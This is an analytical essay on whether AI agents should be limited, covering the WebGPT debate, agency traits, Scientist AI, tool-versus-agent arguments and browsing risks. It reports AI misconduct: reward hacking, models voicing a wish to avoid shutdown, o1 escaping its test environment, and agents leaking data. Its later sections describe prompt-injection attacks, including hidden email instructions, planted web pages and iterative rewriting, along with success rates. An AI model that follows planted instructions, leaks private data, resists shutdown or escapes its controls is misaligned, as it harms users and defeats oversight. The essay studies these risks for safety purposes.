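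It is hard to say how much of a precedent WebGPT set. A commenter pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with a search engine six months earlier. That model wrote a query and received documents, whereas WebGPT decided when to search again and which links to follow. Later agents are more like WebGPT in this respect. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) mentions WebGPT alongside Adept's agent, ChatGPT's plug-ins and AutoGPT, a program that calls GPT-4 repeatedly to work toward a goal.

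So the field did go in the direction Habryka feared. But Chan and colleagues also describe commercial, military and scientific incentives to build more agentic systems, and those incentives would have existed without WebGPT.

Whether early agents set good precedents also depends on how their developers behave later. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Hilton gave his opinion that OpenAI released models partly to learn about safety and that its leaders cared about existential risk. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions, though he did not specify which. He also warned readers that the company and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. Even without those specifics, this is a significant change for someone who led WebGPT and had hoped that such projects would set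 good precedents.

Habryka had assumed that people worked on WebGPT mainly to make models more capable, and was surprised to learn how many of them cared primarily about safety. He still thought the case for the project was weak.

### How much of OpenAI's risk?

Christiano would have judged WebGPT very differently if it had accounted for 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought it definitely accounted for more than that, and suggested 1% as a more reasonable starting point. The project seemed close to commercial use and probably made OpenAI better at reinforcement learning in general. He estimated it occupied 4 to 5% of the company's research staff, or about six or seven of the 145 or so researchers in Hilton's count.

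They were partly counting different things. Christiano meant the direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training more intelligent models and from releasing AI that the public might use in unexpected ways. He agreed that also counting indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, would move his estimate toward the project's share of the company's activities.

Both figures could therefore be correct. As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of OpenAI's total risk was indirect, and that WebGPT contributed 4.5% of the indirect risk, the same as its share of the staff, but only 0.05% of the direct risk. Its share of the total would then be 0.2 × 4.5% + 0.8 × 0.05%, or 0.94%. This is close to Habryka's 1%, while the 0.05% share of the direct risk is below Christiano's limit of 0.1%.

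Disagreement remains about how much weight the indirect effects deserve. Christiano had told the WebGPT team early on that the case for serious risk was very weak. He thought the best argument against the project was that an impressive demonstration might draw more people into the field. He could imagine this making publication harmful overall, though he did not believe it did. Neither man's percentage can settle the disagreement, because even 1% might be worth accepting if the project reduced the risk elsewhere by more.

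### Harms that do not require a very capable AI

Chan and colleagues make a case against agents that depends much less on future superhuman systems. They identify four traits that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes up the results. With a system like WebGPT, the person only has to give the topic, and no longer needs to choose the papers or may be unable to.

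Chan and colleagues do not match the traits to particular restrictions on agents, but the Lisbon booking shows how they might correspond.

| Trait | Meaning | In the Lisbon booking | Limit that could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The user gives a goal without saying how to reach it | "Find me somewhere to stay near the venue" | Exact instructions, or questions before each choice |
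| Directness of impact | The system affects the world with no person in between | The agent pays for the room | Read-only access, or approval before payment |
| Goal-directedness | The system acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective | The agent pursues the lowest price and ignores the noise from the street | A time cap stops the search but leaves the objective unchanged |
| Long-term planning | Decisions depend on one another over a long period | The agent books a non-refundable flight before it has found a room | Shorter tasks, with a review between them |

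An approval button therefore reduces directness but may leave the other traits unchanged. A system can also work autonomously while having little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues describe factory robots that work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, and call them autonomous but not agentic. A sandbox similarly lets a software agent work alone for hours without affecting anything outside it.

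Chan and colleagues expect harms that are often slow and spread over many people. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each of its recommendations may have looked unimportant. They also discuss social media systems trained by reinforcement learning to keep people engaged over long periods. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users want or believe if this makes them easier to keep engaged. As institutions hand over more decisions to AI systems, people may also lose the ability to govern themselves collectively, or the companies that build the systems may gain too much power.

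Responsibility is a separate issue from the four traits. The engineers who design an autonomous system are often far from its consequences, which makes it easier for them to avoid blame. Chan and colleagues insist that people remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also blame company culture and economic pressure.

Much of this is a forecast. The rent algorithm is evidence that automated decisions can do widespread harm, but it isn't clear that making the system less agentic would have prevented that harm. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023, when language-model agents were unreliable, and acknowledged that technical obstacles might slow progress. They expected developers to release more agentic systems despite the failures, and developers did.

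*The AI Agent Index* (2025), which preceded the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, makes the same argument about newer agents and attributes their distinctive risks to the same four traits. A chatbot can write malicious code, but someone has to use it, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. The index also warns that as agents take on longer tasks with less oversight, users may come to trust and depend on them. A large platform company running an agent could gain influence over the agent's users and the businesses the agent deals with. A hotel might then depend on the company's agent for guests, even if every guest approves the booking.

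### Which limits reduce which hazards

A limited agent can be almost harmless to use and still be hazardous because of how its developers trained it or the precedent it sets. Habryka's case against WebGPT was mostly about training and precedent, so evidence that WebGPT did no damage would not refute it.

Restrictions work best on the hazards of use. An agent with read-only access can't directly delete a file, and one that must ask before paying can't waste money unless someone approves the payment. If the restrictions hold, any remaining harm must come through a person, as with a chatbot. For example, someone might rely on an answer that WebGPT supported with misleading references. Approval does little to prevent harm that accumulates across many users. A landlord who reviews every suggested rent may see nothing wrong with any of them, and can't tell how many other landlords are following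 the same advice. Preventing that harm would require limits on how widely landlords can use one system, rather than on what the system may do without approval.

Restrictions that a developer adds at release cannot change what the model already learned in training. During training, the developer could instead use stored web pages or imitation websites, remove commands that change anything, and reward short steps that people can check. Anthropic did part of this when it trained its computer-use model on simple programs without internet access.

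Training an agent offline prevents permanent side effects, but the training can still reward agency. Chan and colleagues describe a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went off the track and drove in circles forever, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The system learned the wrong behaviour even though the game was completely contained. A system that behaves well in offline training may also act quite differently in a new environment, so a developer who protects the internet during training may know less about what the agent will do once it is online.

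The experiments that Chan and colleagues cite give some support to both Habryka and Christiano. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. This fits Habryka's worry, although a model may not pursue the goals it expresses. Other researchers found that reward hacking can increase abruptly as models become larger or train for longer, because more capable models are better at exploiting their reward. This fits Christiano's view that capability is the main source of danger.

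Restricting one agent does very little to stop it from setting a precedent, because competitors can copy the agent without copying its restrictions. The developer could announce in advance which safeguards it considers necessary and at what point it will stop, which is roughly what Habryka wanted from OpenAI. Chan and colleagues suggest a rule for every developer, under which society would set a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in areas such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military.

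Such a rule would need a way to measure agency. In 2023, researchers had tests for parts of it, such as long-term planning, and Chan and colleagues called for more. The rule could use Feng and colleagues' five levels to set a threshold for how much an agent decides without its user, but an agent at level 4 might plan ten minutes ahead or a month ahead.

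## The case for keeping agents limited permanently

Some researchers think that limits on agents should be permanent, rather than relaxed as developers gain experience. They disagree about what to limit. Some would let agents act as long as people control what they can do. Others would build highly capable systems that only answer questions and have no goals. Both groups have to explain why companies would keep the limits when a competitor could profit by removing them.

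### Stopping short of full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They grade a system by how much of the program's behaviour the model determines, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels depend on the user's role.

| Level | What the model determines | In the trip example |
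|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The program displays the model's description of a hotel |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model sends a question to the flight page or the hotel page |
| Tool call | Which tool the program runs, and with what inputs | The model starts a hotel search and fills in the dates |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | The model searches, compares and books with the tools its developer supplied |
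| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes a program to reach an airline that its tools don't cover |

Mitchell and colleagues studied how risk changes between levels of autonomy by collecting statements about what agents do and the good or harm that might result. The team drew these from research, industry surveys, case studies, marketing and news. They grouped the statements under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each. They concluded that it increases risk for nine values. They thought it could either help or harm the other five, which include efficiency and equity.

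Accuracy is one of the nine. If a model misunderstands a request, a tool-calling system may run the wrong tool once, but a multi-step agent can base a series of actions on the mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues' case for stopping below the top level depends heavily on security. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee, and might get around human controls. Mitchell and colleagues would apply the same limit to AGI. They want developers to build reliable ways to override agents and to find ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. The title of another paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), expresses much the same view.

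Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a nuclear war. It is less relevant to a coding agent whose changes a person can reverse.

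The review gathers what people expect from agents more than what agents have done, and its count of values doesn't measure the size of each risk. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they also say agents become more helpful at each level. It is also unclear which systems they would rule out. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, usually under some constraints, so whether the definition covers them depends on how firm those constraints are.

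### Prediction without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joins Cohen and other colleagues in proposing a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. They think an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. A system has goals if it prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence, but it would have no goals and could affect the world only through its answers.

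An ordinary language model would be unsuitable, even without tools, because it learns to imitate people, and some people lie or put their own survival first. It also learns what people write, which may not be true. If someone writes "AI will never surpass humans", a reader can be certain only that someone wrote it. Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence and look for possible explanations, such as that the claim is true or that the writer had some other reason to make it.

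The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories about what caused the data and give more weight to those that are short and predict the data well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the average.

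Suppose that trees along a road are dying. The world model gives a 60% weight to the theory that road salt is killing them and 40% to the theory that a fungus is. Flushing the soil with water has a 90% chance of saving a tree if salt is the cause, and a 10% chance if a fungus is. The inference machine calculates the overall chance that flushing will save a tree as 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. A network that had settled on the salt theory would give an overconfident 90%. Bengio and colleagues want the answers to be calibrated, which means that things the system considers 58% likely happen about 58% of the time.

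The world model could also generate cases to train the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. Playing well takes a large neural network, but a computer can generate any number of training games from the rules. Although the researchers expect more computing power to make agents more dangerous, they expect it to make Scientist AI safer, because each question has only one correct probability and more computation should bring the network's estimate closer to it.

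These methods have worked only on a small scale. When Bengio and colleagues wrote the proposal, researchers had used them to find short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading language models.

### Choosing an experiment without wanting a result

Scientists also choose which experiments to run, which seems like something an agent would do. Scientist AI would rate each possible experiment by its information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is correct.

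In the example of the dying trees, someone could flush the soil around one tree. If the tree recovers, the weight of the salt theory rises from 60% to about 93%, and if it dies, the weight falls to about 14%. The experiment reduces the uncertainty from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.46 bits, an information gain of about 0.51 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Measuring the trees' height would provide no information if both theories predicted the same height.

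The rating does not depend on whether salt or fungus turns out to be the cause, so it gives the system no incentive to favour either result. The system would also learn to choose experiments through simulation. It would propose an experiment, pick a theory at random according to the weights, and simulate the result if that theory were true. After many simulations, one network would learn to estimate the information gain, and another would learn to suggest informative experiments more often. People would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data.

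A system that rates experiments by how much they reveal still prefers some actions to others. The most informative experiment might be dangerous or involve tampering with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of Scientist AI screen the experiments for danger. They would also have the system make its calculations about an imagined world that it cannot affect, and bar it from suggesting experiments that involve tampering. This part of the design therefore relies on safeguards as well as on the absence of goals.

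### Using Scientist AI to check agents

Bengio and colleagues think companies may build powerful agents anyway, so they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The guardrail would consider several plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an action breaks the rule under each, and block the action if the risk is too high.

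Suppose an agent may not expose customers' private data, and it is about to publish a list of purchases with the names removed. The guardrail might give 70% weight to an interpretation of the rule that allows this and 30% to one that forbids it because people could work out who the customers are. If the developer has set the guardrail to block any action with more than a 5% chance of breaking the rule, it blocks the list. A system that considered only the likelier interpretation would let the agent publish it.

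The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find ways around it. Scientist AI would therefore have to keep up with the best agents while using a training method that nobody has proved at that scale. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing language model as the guardrail, which would be easier but offer weaker assurance.

### What LawZero has produced

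Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It has also published research on whether language models can detect noise added to their internal activity, an ability that might help a model tell that it is in training.

Its main publication on the safety of Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), is a mathematical argument about whether training might accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. The main protection is a rule that training must never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but developers must not select it because those effects were good, or even because its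 answers made the world easier to predict. They can still add later observations to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with giving no answers. It then proves a limit on how likely training is to produce one:

*chance of a dangerous predictor* ≤ *C* × *R*

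If all possible untrained predictors are sorted into groups with similar errors on the training objective, *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. As a hypothetical example, if no group had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

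The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require the predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

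They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors might well have a common cause. If the predictor underestimated the harm of flattery, for example, it might approve thousands of flattering replies, and the chance of it making all those errors would be close to the chance of it having that one flaw. Training would penalise the flaw if it covered enough similar cases. Researchers have to test whether this happens in practice.

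Bengio and colleagues cannot calculate *C* or *R* directly for a real system, so they suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also specify what the step that separates facts from people's claims must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that developers build around the predictor.

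Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero has published a detailed design and a conditional safety argument, but neither shows that a Scientist AI can match the best agents.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions among LawZero's current research directions. In these designs, the predictor would have no goals, and separate code that people can inspect would search, use tools and act. The 2025 proposal also leaves open whether people should eventually build a superintelligent agent, perhaps to defend against a hostile one, and suggests using Scientist AI to find out whether that could be done safely. For Bengio, then, the permanent limit applies to the predictor but might not apply to everything people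 build with it.

### Services and bounded systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way to manage without a general agent, which he called comprehensive AI services. Developers would build many systems that each do a particular job, instead of one agent that pursues goals across every kind of work. Together, the services could do whatever a general AI could, including developing new services. For the trip to Lisbon, one service might find flights, another might compare hotels, and the user would put the results together.

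*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as assuming that concerns about the danger from agents are important. The post adds that anyone who could build aligned general AI could probably build misaligned agents with the same methods.

"Bounded AI" is a looser term for systems capable enough for a particular job but whose effects stay within limits people set beforehand. Bengio and colleagues accept some narrow agents of this kind, such as one that drives a car or runs a drug-discovery robot. Developers would restrict both what these agents know and what they can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents might still collude. Yudkowsky's warning also applies here, since a system may work out a forbidden skill from the general skills it needs for its job.

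### Why agents might beat tools

Someone could easily turn Drexler's services into an agent by writing a program that sends the results of one service to the next and decides what to do after that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and tell it what happened.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will have strong reasons to let AIs act on their own. He compares agents with "tool" AIs, which only provide information and leave every action to people. Agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for someone to read and approve their suggestions. A company whose agent books a thousand trips while its competitor's staff are still reviewing ten will probably win the customers.

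Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves choosing actions. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to try. A tool depends on people to make these choices, so it will learn more slowly. If he is right, keeping AI as a tool would make it less intelligent as well as less convenient, and competition would lead developers to remove the limits for both reasons.

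*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about planning. Suppose a company asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the company's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone on the staff, so the best plan might be to let the AI do the work. This argument assumes only that the tool gives good advice, not that it wants more power.

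Developers may also get agents when they only meant to build better tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

Events since early 2025 mostly support Gwern's prediction about competition. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because such an agent could drain a user's bank account. By the end of that year, Staufer and colleagues had found a browser agent that did not stop for approval once it started.

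### What could keep the limits in place

One reply to Gwern is that people may not need the best possible agent. Bengio and colleagues mention protein-folding AI, which has helped biologists without pursuing goals of its own. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written and that the models did not choose. So Gwern's argument about learning seems too strong if it means a system must act to become highly capable.

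Scientist AI is partly an attempt to get the advantages Gwern describes without an agent, since it would choose informative experiments and generate its own practice cases. It might not learn as fast as an agent would. The comparison with Go is only partly reassuring, because the programs that mastered Go learned by playing to win, so they had a goal, although it concerned only the game.

People can also stop approving each action an agent takes while keeping other limits on it. High-speed trading firms let programs buy and sell shares on their own because a person would be far too slow, but they tightly restrict what the programs can do. This example supports bounded agents more than it supports Scientist AI, and the approach works best for jobs with a clear boundary. An agent that runs a whole business would need much wider access.

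A fair test would give the same agent the same jobs, once with a person approving its important actions and once without. It would have to measure how many jobs the agent finished, how much of the person's time was used, and any damage done. If Gwern is right, the unsupervised agent will get more done. Mitchell and colleagues could accept that and still prefer supervision if it prevented enough harm.

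If agents do have an advantage, only rules can stop companies from pursuing it. Bengio and colleagues compare the race to build powerful agents to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which each side risked a disaster that would have harmed both. They think the only solution is global coordination, and that useful AI without agency would make coordination easier.

In an invented example, two companies each earn 10 if both keep their agents limited. If only one removes the limits, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. If both remove them, accidents and lower prices leave each with 8. Each company earns more by removing the limits whatever the other does, so both remove them and earn 8 instead of 10. If regulators caught every violation, a fine of more than 4 would make it more profitable for both to keep the limits. If regulators caught only half, the fine would have to be more than 8. But if limited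 agents improved until removing the limits gained a company only 1, a fine of just over 1 would be enough, provided every violation was caught.

Regulators might catch far fewer than half. A company can often remove a limit by changing a setting, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether somebody has connected a question-answering system to a program that acts on its answers. The limit on scaling that Christiano thought more realistic would be easier to check, because large training runs are easier to notice than a changed setting.

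Permanent limits could also do harm if they eventually failed. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that people will build agents anyway, and that better planning tools will make those agents more dangerous. It therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, which is nearly the opposite of what Bengio proposes. This makes sense only if the limits are likely to fail, because if they would last, speeding up agents would create the danger that the limits were preventing. Limits that lasted only ten years, however, could create the kind of overhang that Christiano warned about.

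## Why search and browsing are not passive

Developers usually let an agent look things up before they give it any other power, and many people who want permanent limits on agents would still allow this. Searching and browsing can cause harm, though they seem harmless because the agent appears only to read. Each request can contain private text and may cause the website to do something, and the page that comes back can contain instructions meant for the agent.

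### What a request can change

A browser normally sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit something, such as a form. Web standards classify GET as "safe". MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that safe requests are read-only, so browsers can fetch pages in advance without risking harm to the server.

The official definition is more cautious. In the version quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident*, a request is safe if the program sending it neither asks for a change nor expects one. The server may still make a change, even a harmful one, but the sender is not accountable for it. According to an early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected's *Safe Methods*, nobody can ensure a GET request has no side effects, and on some sites they are considered a feature.

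"Safe" therefore settles who is to blame for a change, but does not guarantee that nothing will change. This is good enough for a person who clicks a link without knowing what it does, but less so for an agent. Suppose a hotel sends a traveller a link that cancels her booking when anyone opens it. An agent that opens the link to read the cancellation terms will cancel the booking by accident, and one that has worked out what the link does could cancel it on purpose, using only its permission to read.

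When OpenAI announced WebGPT in 2021, it acknowledged that the model's searches and clicks "can have side-effects". OpenAI considered the risk small because the model was weak, but expected the risk to grow as models became more capable.

The announcement prompted an online discussion about whether OpenAI had let GPT out of the box. One participant replied that OpenAI's business was advancing AI, and that nobody should have expected it to isolate such a small model. Another thought GPT was out. OpenAI allowed only requests that are supposed to change nothing, but such requests had logged people out of websites, deleted files and banned users. This was one reason browsers had cut back on fetching links in advance. The same participant concluded that organisations capable of building AGI would not keep it in a box, so boxing had always been irrelevant.

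In 2023, OpenAI limited ChatGPT's first browsing plug-in to GET requests, and claimed only that this reduced some kinds of risk. Browser agents can now fill in forms, click buttons and download files, as Anthropic points out, so even this partial protection is often missing.

Accidental side effects usually do little damage, because most websites only record the visit. The side effects matter more if the agent is logged in to someone's accounts or can open links meant for one person, such as those in an email inbox.

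### What a query gives away

Search engines and websites receive whatever text an agent sends them, and they can keep it. MDN notes that a server may log even "safe" (read-only) requests. An agent that has read something private can therefore disclose it just by looking something up. For example, a lawyer might ask an agent to check a confidential plan to buy a competitor. If the agent searches for both companies' names along with "merger rules", the search provider can guess the plan, even though nobody has attacked the agent and it is doing what the lawyer asked.

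WebGPT had little information to leak, because people gave it only a question. It also couldn't write its own web addresses, and a web address can carry text to whoever runs the site. An agent with access to private files and an ordinary browser has neither protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents disclose data they shouldn't. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task had a safe solution. The rate of data exfiltration, or unauthorised release of data, was 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

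OpenAI then gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask the user. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but its exfiltration rate fell only to 8.8%. Astra's exfiltration rate was 4.5%, no better than before. This may be because a purchase is an obvious moment to ask for permission, whereas a disclosure can look like any other step. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

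### Instructions in the reading matter

In prompt injection, an attacker tries to control an agent through text it reads. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email containing hidden instructions to send out all recent internal messages. If the attack works, the agent follows those instructions as if they came from the user. An attacker can also put such instructions on a public web page, where they may affect any agent that reads them, even if the attacker doesn't know whose agent it is.

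A model can't reliably separate data from commands because it receives both as text in a single transcript. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's words more authority, but the model still has to interpret the labels. It has no equivalent of an ordinary database field, which can store a customer's name without the database ever running it as a command.

A model cannot ignore every instruction it reads. If a user asks an agent to install a program, the agent has to follow the installation guide. Web pages are also full of harmless instructions, such as "click here to continue". Whether the agent should follow one depends on what the user wanted, and the model may misjudge this.

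According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these attacks are particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, security expert Schneier (2026) says he thinks the attacks can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

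Better recognition of attacks would only partly help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, had 15 models carry out tasks on web pages that contained planted instructions, and separately asked each model whether the pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instructions, the same model identified the attack when asked to look for one.

Most of these attacks came from real websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, and they collected suspicious pages that a deployed agent had read over about a year. They checked the pages with other models, which classified about 58,000 as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent. This supports the argument for learning from limited agents, since researchers could not have collected these pages this way without an agent in use. But the agent's users were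 exposed to the attacks while the pages were being collected.

The instructions may also appear to come from another AI agent. In one OpenAI test, a browsing agent could find a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour.

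### How often the attacks work

An attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Later models do much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, describes a test with 129 browser scenarios and ten attacks on the model in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released about two months earlier. The successes came from 11 scenarios, in which the attacks worked more than 40% of the time on average. An attacker who finds one of these weaknesses therefore has a good chance of succeeding again.

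No attack succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which checks both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that attacks' true success rate is zero. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI also report results from Gray Swan, which tests AI security. It attacks agents to try to make them do irreversible harm, such as stealing data, while they code, use computers or work with other tools. Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Sol, for example, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

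Chen and colleagues gave attackers a greater advantage. If an attack failed, their program used the agent's response to rewrite the planted text, making up to 64 attempts on each task. The original text worked on at most 4% of tasks against each of the seven models they attacked. After rewriting, the attacks worked on about 31% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Added defences | Attacks that succeeded |
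|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | None | 3.70% of attempts |
| Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | None |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 | None | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Up to 15 | OpenAI's safeguards | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
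| Chen and colleagues, 1,024 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 | None | 30.66% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, 1,024 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 | None | 65.23% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, 1,024 tasks | Kimi K2 | Up to 64 | None | 95.41% of tasks |

Sonnet 5 did far better in Anthropic's browser test, where attacks succeeded in 9 of the 129 scenarios. Chen and colleagues allowed more attempts and also counted an attack as successful if it corrupted the agent's answer. Such attacks worked on Sonnet 5 in 40.57% of cases, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. These models were much better at refusing to make a harmful change than at giving a correct answer, so a read-only restriction would prevent the attacks they already resist best.

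Real attackers usually get fewer attempts than these tests allow. They don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But one page can reach many agents. A single Gray Swan attack succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time. At that rate, a page that 50,000 agents read would hijack about 100 of them. Anthropic described a 1% success rate against an earlier version of its browser agent as a meaningful risk.

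Users may not be able to find comparable figures for the agent they use. VentureBeat compared documents available by June 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for browsers, OpenAI had published a single score for agents connected to other services, and Google had published nothing on prompt injection for Gemini 3.

### An assistant that can read mail but not send it

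Suppose a traveller lets an assistant read her mailbox and search the web, but not send mail. She asks which messages about her Lisbon trip need attention and tells it to look up anything unclear. Her mailbox also contains a confidential contract and a message in which a stranger has planted instructions for the assistant.

| What could go wrong | Does it need an attacker? | Does the ban on sending mail stop it? |
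|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails the contract to the stranger | Usually | Yes |
| It opens a link from the hotel and cancels the booking | No | No |
| It searches the web for details from the contract | No | No |
| It includes part of the contract in a request to the stranger's website | Usually | No |
| It reports that the hotel has new bank details, which belong to the stranger | Usually | No |

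The restriction is still worthwhile. If the program enforces it, the assistant can't forward the contract by email or write to her colleagues in her name, even if the planted text takes control of the model. Anthropic warns that prompt injection is especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for its user. This assistant seems able only to read private data, but a web request is also an action, and it can disclose what the assistant has read.

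Researchers have demonstrated a similar leak on a work assistant with access to a folder, according to VentureBeat's February article. Private data went to a destination that the assistant's restrictions permitted. The demonstration used files rather than a mailbox, but it shows that an agent can leak data without permission to send mail.

If the assistant reports false bank details, the traveller may make the payment herself. A rule that she must approve every payment won't help her if the assistant's summary is her only source of information.

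### What reduces the remaining harms

A developer can separate private data from untrusted content. One assistant could read the mailbox without web access, and another could search the web without seeing any mail, so it would have no contract to disclose. But the traveller would have to copy the hotel's name and dates from one to the other, and neither could compare her confirmation with the hotel's website.

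Even this arrangement leaves private and untrusted text together, because anyone can send her an email. The developer could limit the first assistant to messages from people she knows, but it might then miss a message from a new hotel. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* also describes a Microsoft technique called spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. This keeps the assistant more useful than limiting its senders would, but it still depends on the model to ignore any instructions in that text.

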